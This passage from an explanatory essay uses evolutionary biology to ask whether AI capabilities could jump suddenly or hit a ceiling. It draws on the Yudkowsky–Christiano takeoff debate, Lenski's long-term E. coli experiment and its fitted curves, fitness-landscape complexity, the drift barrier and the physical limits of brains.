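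Some writers also conclude from evolution that ability can rise suddenly. Human and chimpanzee ancestors separated only about 6 million years ago, a short time compared with the history of nervous systems, yet only humans have landed on the Moon. If a small change in brains caused this difference, a small change in an AI system might have a similarly large effect.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, gave an economic version of this argument in 2013. A larger brain uses more energy, so selection favors it only if the benefit outweighs the extra energy use. Hominid brains kept growing, which Yudkowsky took as evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful, presumably because the brain's wiring was improving. Better algorithms might similarly make additional computing power more useful to an AI system. But the growth of hominid brains is evidence about how much brain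 size helped hominids reproduce, and Yudkowsky did not treat it as a direct measure of how intelligence grows with size.

In a 2018 essay on how suddenly AI might advance, Paul Christiano replied that chimpanzees are bad at science and engineering mainly because evolution never selected them for anything like it. Humans outperform chimpanzees by a much smaller margin on tasks that mattered to chimpanzees. Once selection started to favour general ability, progress could have been fairly continuous. AI developers select for useful abilities from the start, so a system at the "chimpanzee" stage should already be useful, and its successors should improve on it more gradually.

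One objection is that evolution always selected for reproduction, and humans did far better than chimpanzees by that standard too. Christiano's defenders answer that selection favours traits with immediate benefits. An ability to accumulate culture may bring little benefit to the first individuals who have it, even if it eventually lets their descendants dominate the planet. Developers can look further ahead and pursue such an ability on purpose. This reply works only if developers would recognise the equivalent change in an AI system before it had a large effect. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's argument but describes its own reasoning as speculative, and its author moved only slightly towards expecting very fast progress. Yudkowsky and Christiano later debated the 2018 essay at length.

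Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, offers a different explanation. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields.) Most animals pass on their genes but almost nothing they have learned, while humans also pass on knowledge through culture. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of this learning survives, culture should advance about 100,000 times faster than genes.

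On this account, the sudden rise came when culture allowed learning to accumulate. Brains had been learning quickly all along, but most of what they learned had been lost. Pope sees no similar waste for AI to recover, since developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and don't discard a billion rounds of learning for every change they keep. Repeated reinforcement learning also retains earlier learning, because each training step starts from the weights the last one produced. Pope still thinks progress could accelerate if AI systems did AI research or gathered their own data, but thinks people should judge this from evidence about AI.

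The weakest part of Pope's account is its biology. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's history of evolution misleading and disputes the claim that other animals lose everything they learn. Shulman and Bostrom mention that wild crows pass on patterns of tool use. Some animals therefore had culture without developing science, and Pope's calculation doesn't explain why only humans kept building on theirs. A change in individual brains might still be part of the explanation.

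Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He compares the genome to the code of a training program, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and evolution to developers adjusting the code between runs. But he thinks Pope's explanation concentrates on how people pass ideas along and leaves out that they also have to select the good ideas and keep building on them.

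Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, without new data or a proof checker, because they can tell whether an idea makes sense, and that judgement improves with practice. In a comment on his essay, Byrnes adds that humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago. He expects a large change when AI systems can learn in this open-ended way in any field, though probably over more than a single training run. In January 2025, he thought public models could not yet learn this way to any significant degree.

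In the discussion of his essay, Pope accepts that a model could learn without outside help wherever it has a generation–verification gap, up to the limit of its judgement, which might also improve. Byrnes thinks human judgement can keep improving even without an outside source of right answers. In Song and colleagues' experiments, however, the gap almost disappeared after two or three rounds. The history of human culture makes it more plausible that some learners can keep the gap from closing, but those learners were communities that could also test many of their ideas against the world.

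## What does evolution show about where improvement stops?

Nobody measured human intelligence while it evolved, so fossils and living species can't show how the gains changed over time. Bacteria are much easier to follow because they reproduce within hours, and researchers can freeze a sample, revive it years later and compare it with its descendants. In 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski began an experiment of this kind with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. It has now passed 75,000 generations, according to the review *Bacterial evolution during human infection*. That many human generations would take almost two million years.

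### Lenski's experiment with E. coli

Lenski started twelve populations of bacteria from the same strain. Every day, researchers move a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply until the glucose runs out, after about 6.6 doublings. The liquid, the temperature and the routine stay the same, so the experiment resembles a training run with a fixed F.

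Researchers measure progress by mixing evolved bacteria with a reference strain, such as the ancestor, and letting the two compete for food. Fitness, w, is the evolved bacteria's growth rate divided by the reference strain's. If the evolved bacteria double 7.5 times in a day while the ancestor doubles 5 times, w is 1.5. If the two start that day in equal numbers, the evolved bacteria end it nearly six times as numerous as the ancestor.

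For about the first 2,000 generations, fitness rose in steps as mutations with large benefits took over. Then progress slowed considerably, which, as *What is adaptation by natural selection?* notes, might suggest an upper limit. Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data:

hyperbola: w = 1 + at/(t + b)

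power law: w = (bt + 1)^a

Here t is the number of generations, and each curve has its own constants a and b. The hyperbola has a ceiling of 1 + a. Its best fit had a = 0.7007 and b = 4,431, so it predicted that fitness would never pass 1.70. The power law's best fit had a = 0.0950 and b = 0.00515. It has no ceiling, but every tenfold increase in the number of generations multiplies fitness by only about 1.24. (The logarithm of fitness therefore grows roughly like the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.)

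Both curves fitted well, but the power law fitted better. It also accurately predicted the later gains when Wiser and colleagues fitted the curves to only the early part of the data, such as the first 20,000 generations. The hyperbola consistently underestimated those gains.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, then checked both curves against another 10,000 generations. The expected changes were small, so they ran more than 1,100 competitions with nine of the populations:

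| Generations | Gain predicted by the hyperbola | Gain predicted by the power law | Observed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Average fitness rose in all nine populations in both periods. The bacteria did slightly better than the power law predicted, though the difference was only marginally significant. *Microbial Experimental Evolution* points out that a biologist of the 1990s might have expected them to reach an optimum within a few thousand generations.

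### Why slowing gains don't reveal a ceiling

The hyperbola's ceiling was too low, but there could still be a higher one. Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, fitted both kinds of curve again and found the power law only narrowly ahead. It accounted for 70.1% of the variation in fitness, compared with 68.2% for the hyperbola. (Wiser and colleagues had reported a closer fit for both because they compared the curves with averages across populations.)

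Fink and Manhart used a slightly different power law, w = 1 + (0.000007t)^0.3. It's easy to construct a curve that has a ceiling and stays within 0.004 of theirs from generation 2,000 to generation 60,000. One example is w = 1 + 10x/(10 + x), where x = (0.0000094t)^0.318. Its ceiling is 11. These are the fitness values that the four curves predict:

| Generations | Hyperbola (ceiling 1.70) | Power law of Wiser and colleagues | Power law of Fink and Manhart | Constructed curve (ceiling 11) |
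|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 1 million | 1.70 | 2.25 | 2.79 | 2.69 |
| 1 billion | 1.70 | 4.3 | 15 | 7.5 |

The last two curves both predict a gain of 5.2% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, almost exactly what Lenski and colleagues observed. The data are therefore strong evidence against a ceiling of 1.70, but we can't use them to tell a ceiling of 11 from no ceiling. Ceilings fitted to the early part of a language-model training run have the same weakness.

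The curve also gives little evidence about why progress slowed. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) found that a slowing fitness curve does little to distinguish between competing models. Even models in which mutations don't directly affect each other's benefits can produce a slowing curve.

The power law can't hold forever. *E. coli* has about 4.6 million letters of DNA, and the number of possible genomes of that length is finite, so one of them must have the highest fitness in this environment. But that limit could be too far away to matter. When Wiser and colleagues extended their power law millions of generations into the future, it still predicted growth rates that some species of bacteria can reach.

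As with playing strength in Hex, the choice of unit can affect whether progress seems to stop. Fink and Manhart simulated bacteria whose fitness per daily cycle levelled off while their fitness per generation kept rising. In the real experiment, both measures kept rising, though the fittest population by one measure was not the fittest by the other.

The bacteria's environment may also have changed, even though the experimental routine was fixed. In *New discovery challenges long-held evolutionary theory* (2017), the biologist Mike McDonald, who helped track mutations over about 60,000 generations, suggests that the bacteria keep adapting because they alter their own surroundings. *Evolution and stability of complex microbial communities driven by trade-offs* describes how, even in this simple setting, some bacteria split into strains that coexisted for thousands of generations. If McDonald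 is right, the experiment partly resembles self-play, where improvement changes the task. But Lenski and colleagues see no reason why such interactions should steadily raise fitness relative to a distant ancestor, so they attribute those gains to the parts of the environment that stayed constant.

A different environment can allow much faster gains. *Antibiotic susceptibility of Escherichia coli is affected by evolutionary history* reports that the fitness of bacteria rose by 56% over 1,000 generations with nitrogen in short supply. In the carbon-limited environment of Lenski's experiment, bacteria showed no significant change over the same number of generations.

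### A breakthrough after 31,500 generations

The liquid in Lenski's experiment also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for each molecule of glucose. The original strain couldn't use citrate as food under these conditions. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one population evolved the ability to do so after about 31,500 generations. By generation 33,000, bacteria that could use all the citrate dominated that population. After 30 years of the experiment, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability.

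The fitness curves showed no sign of this beforehand. They also exclude its effect, because the standard competition test no longer works for bacteria that eat citrate.

Blount and colleagues revived frozen samples to see whether the ability would evolve again. It rarely did, and never in bacteria from before generation 20,000. Something in the population's earlier history had made the ability more likely to evolve.

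In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) inserted the first citrate mutation into strains from different times. It seemed to raise the original ancestor's fitness by about 1%, though the evidence was weak, and it raised fitness by about 2% in the strain where it had evolved. Among 23 other strains, it clearly helped four and harmed eleven, five of which lost more than 20% of their fitness.

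Leon and colleagues conclude that competition at first kept the bacteria from evolving to use citrate well. Other mutations offered larger gains from glucose, so bacteria with a weak ability to use citrate would have died out before further mutations could improve it. The citrate mutation was then harmful for a period. It succeeded only after other mutations had removed the harm and adaptation to glucose had slowed.

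Slow progress on glucose therefore helped make a much larger gain possible. Policy gradients can also lead to a quick improvement instead of a better one, as in Mei and colleagues' example with three actions.

### Fewer useful changes near a peak

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, where each location is a possible genome and height is fitness. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and biologist, explained in 1930 why random changes should become less useful near a peak. In his geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with n dimensions, one for each trait. The best combination of traits is another point, at distance d. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if the organism ends up closer to the best point. For large n, the probability of this is about:

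P(useful) = 1 − Φ(r√n / (2d))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With 100 traits and mutations of size 0.1, 31% of mutations help at a distance of 1, 16% at a distance of 0.5 and 2.3% at a distance of 0.25. Much smaller mutations still help almost half the time, but each helpful one brings a tiny benefit, and most disappear by chance while they are still rare.

This limit comes mainly from choosing directions at random. Policy gradients largely avoid that, so the limit should slow training much less than it slows evolution.

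### Local peaks and peaks that are too far away

A population can also stop improving at a local peak, where any one mutation alone is harmful even though a better genome exists. Suppose two mutations each lower fitness by 2% on their own but raise it by 5% together. Selection tends to remove each one before the other appears, so the population may never acquire the pair.

Lenski and colleagues suspect that one of their populations is in a poor region of this kind, though perhaps not at a peak. It had the lowest fitness of the nine at generation 40,000. If gains simply shrink as fitness rises, it should have improved faster than most, but it gained the least over the next 20,000 generations.

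*Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) describes a different obstacle, which is that a population may have an upward path to a fitness peak but be unable to complete it in any feasible time. His earlier preprint, *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (2013), considers a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on K other genes. Even with K = 2, some landscapes have starting points from which every upward path to a peak is exponentially long in the number of genes. If path length doubled with every ten genes, for example, a genome with 1,000 genes might need about 10³⁰ steps.

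The preprint also shows that no other evolutionary process could reliably reach a local peak on all such landscapes in a reasonable time. This result assumes that some problems of this type have no fast solution, which most computer scientists accept but no one has proved.

Even a landscape with one peak and no traps can take evolution a very long time to climb. The preprint describes landscapes with n genes where fewer than n steps would always be enough to reach the top. But a population that takes useful mutations as they arise is expected to need a number of steps that grows roughly like e^(n^(1/3)). Ignoring constants, that is about 22,000 steps for 1,000 genes and 10⁴³ for a million genes. Short routes exist, but natural selection can't search for them because it favors mutations only for their immediate benefit.

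*Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) points out that hard landscapes would lead to open-ended evolution, because the population never settles at a peak. Improvement can therefore continue even on a fixed landscape with a definite highest point. The paper also notes that treating fitness as a single number is an idealisation.

These results show that such landscapes are possible, but not that real organisms evolve on them. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026) calls the question underexplored and reports few general results on the length of upward paths. The same caution applies to Li and colleagues' exponential-time result for policy gradients, which also came from a problem built to be hard.

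### Defects too small for selection to remove

Chance also affects which mutations spread, especially in small populations. The biologist Michael Lynch argues that this creates a drift barrier. Selection improves a trait until the next possible improvement is so small that chance outweighs it, and the trait then stays slightly worse than it could be.

A standard formula shows where the barrier lies. For a species like ours, with two copies of each gene, a slightly harmful mutation takes over the population this often, relative to a mutation with no effect:

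x / (eˣ − 1), where x = 4Ns

N is the effective population size, which is often much smaller than the number of individuals, and s is the loss of fitness. Human ancestors are usually estimated to have had a long-term N of around 10,000. At that size, a mutation that lowers fitness by 0.001% spreads through the whole population 81% as often as a harmless one, so selection hardly opposes it. The rate falls to 7% for a loss of 0.01%, and to practically zero for a loss of 0.1%. If N were ten million, selection would almost always remove even the smallest of these defects.

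Lynch's main example is how accurately cells copy DNA. Humans make dozens of times more errors per letter in each generation than bacteria, which have enormous populations. The human error rate is therefore unlikely to be a physical limit, and the same could be true of many details of the human brain.

Noise can create a similar barrier in training if an improvement affects the reward less than the randomness of the sampled attempts does. But developers can lower this barrier by sampling more attempts or taking smaller steps, while a species can't choose its population size.

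### How much can selection teach a genome?

In *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* (2003), the physicist David MacKay asked how quickly selection can add information to a genome. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, and fitness is the number of bits in their better state. Each generation produces twice as many offspring as the environment can support, and the fitter half survives.

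If offspring differ from their parents only through mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents mix their genomes through sex, it can gain an amount proportional to √G, where G is the size of the genome in bits. For a genome of a million bits, half of them already in the better state, this is about 300 bits per generation.

The difference arises because an asexual organism passes on its genome as a unit. If two useful mutations arise in different asexual lineages, the lineages compete, and one mutation usually disappears with the losing lineage. Sex can combine both mutations in one descendant. Lenski's bacteria are asexual, and Wiser and colleagues showed that this competition, together with shrinking benefits from new mutations, is enough to produce their power law.

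MacKay's result is about how fast fitness improves, but that speed can also determine where improvement stops. Harmful mutations keep destroying information in the genome, so fitness levels off once selection adds information no faster than mutation removes it. In MacKay's model, sexual populations can tolerate a mutation rate about √G times higher than asexual ones can.

Policy-gradient training is closer to sexual reproduction in this respect, because a training step can combine information from thousands of attempts in a single set of weights, even though each pass/fail score carries at most one bit. Training can also destroy information. Practice on one kind of task can damage other skills, so an agent might stop improving because it forgets as fast as it learns.

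### Is human intelligence near a general limit?

Each of these limits could stop evolution well below the highest possible intelligence. Brains also face physical constraints that apply less strictly to computers, or not at all:

| Constraint | Human brain | Computer system |
|---|---|---|
| Power | About 20 watts, a fifth of the body's resting energy use | Hundreds of megawatts in a large data centre |
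| Size | A baby's head has to fit through the mother's pelvis | A building, or several connected buildings |
| Signal speed | At most about 100 metres per second | About 200 million metres per second in optical fibre |
| Time to learn | One lifetime, after which most skills are lost | No fixed lifespan, and a copy keeps everything learned |

(The role of birth is disputed. Some researchers think a mother's energy supply limits a baby's brain growth more than her pelvis does.)

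Evolution had to build brains from living cells, which limited their power and speed. Machines don't face the same limits, though more power or speed doesn't automatically produce more intelligence, since a fast computer can run a bad program.

Some evidence suggests that brains are close to a biological optimum. In a larger brain, signals have further to travel, and the connections take up a growing share of the space. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster but need more room and energy. Thinner ones would save space, but *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring* (Faisal, White and Laughlin, 2005) calculates that fibres below about 0.1 micrometres would produce too many false signals. The thinnest fibres in real brains are close to that size.

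Other evidence, from bird brains, suggests that the human brain has room for improvement. *Birds Have Primate-Like Numbers of Neurons in the Forebrain* (Olkowicz et al., 2016) found that parrots and songbirds have on average about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Evolution has therefore produced a denser design than ours, though this doesn't prove that a human brain could use it.

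Human genetic variation also suggests that human intelligence could be higher. Researchers have linked many genetic variants to small differences in intelligence-test scores, and nobody carries all the favourable ones. Suppose 10,000 variants had equal and independent effects, and each person had an even chance of carrying the better version of each. The average person would have 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50, so someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above average. The effects would surely stop adding up long before that, because genes interact and some variants that help with tests may do harm elsewhere. Still, it would be surprising if the best possible combination already existed. The evidence suggests that some parts of the brain are close to what cells allow, but that the brain as a whole is not.

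Some limits apply to any system. No signal can travel faster than light. Some problems have no general method of solution, and others probably take too long to solve on any computer. No amount of thought can replace missing information about the world. Physics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, each operation uses about seven million times that minimum. Even if each operation required 1,000 erasures, the brain would use thousands of times the minimum energy.

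Programs already play Go and chess better than any human, so human ability is not a general limit. The remaining room for improvement is harder to measure in science or law, which have no equivalent of perfect play.

### Two mistaken conclusions

Human intelligence is a poor guide to the maximum possible, although some people infer a ceiling near the human level because evolution stopped there. Humans are a recent result of a process that is still going on. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, or roughly 400 human generations, which is very little time for further changes in the brain. The first species able to build a civilisation will start asking about the limits of intelligence soon after it reaches that level, even if much higher levels are possible.

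Evolution could also stop raising intelligence without reaching any limit, because selection favours whatever leaves more descendants. *Selection Against Variants in the Genome Associated with Educational Attainment* (Kong et al., 2017) found that variants linked to longer education became slightly rarer among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. Education is not the same as intelligence, but the finding shows that selection does not always favour abilities that people value.

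Lenski's bacteria also don't show that training will keep improving an agent forever, because evolution and training run into different obstacles. For example, a policy can lose nearly all its entropy, and with it the ability to learn, whereas mutations keep introducing variety. A single agent can also collapse, while Lenski has twelve populations and frozen earlier samples to fall back on.

Improvement can also continue for a long time without producing broad new abilities. After 50,000 generations, Lenski's bacteria grew about 70% faster than their ancestor in direct competition, but they were still bacteria living on sugar. An agent could likewise keep getting slightly better at the same tasks for years without becoming generally superhuman.

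### What the comparison supports

The analogy with evolution is most useful as a warning that slowing gains are weak evidence of a ceiling. A curve fitted to past progress can miss a change like the evolution of citrate use. The best check is to compare how well competing curves predict later results, as Wiser and colleagues did. Even a successful prediction supports a curve only over the range tested.

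Lenski's experiment also shows the value of repeating a run and keeping old versions. With only one population, biologists would probably have concluded either that *E. coli* never evolves the ability to use citrate under these conditions or that it reliably does so after about 31,500 generations. A single long training run could be just as misleading. Developers could save versions of an agent throughout training, restart from several of them and see whether a new ability appears again. If it appears only in runs that start from later versions, earlier training probably made the ability easier to acquire, even if scores barely changed at the time.
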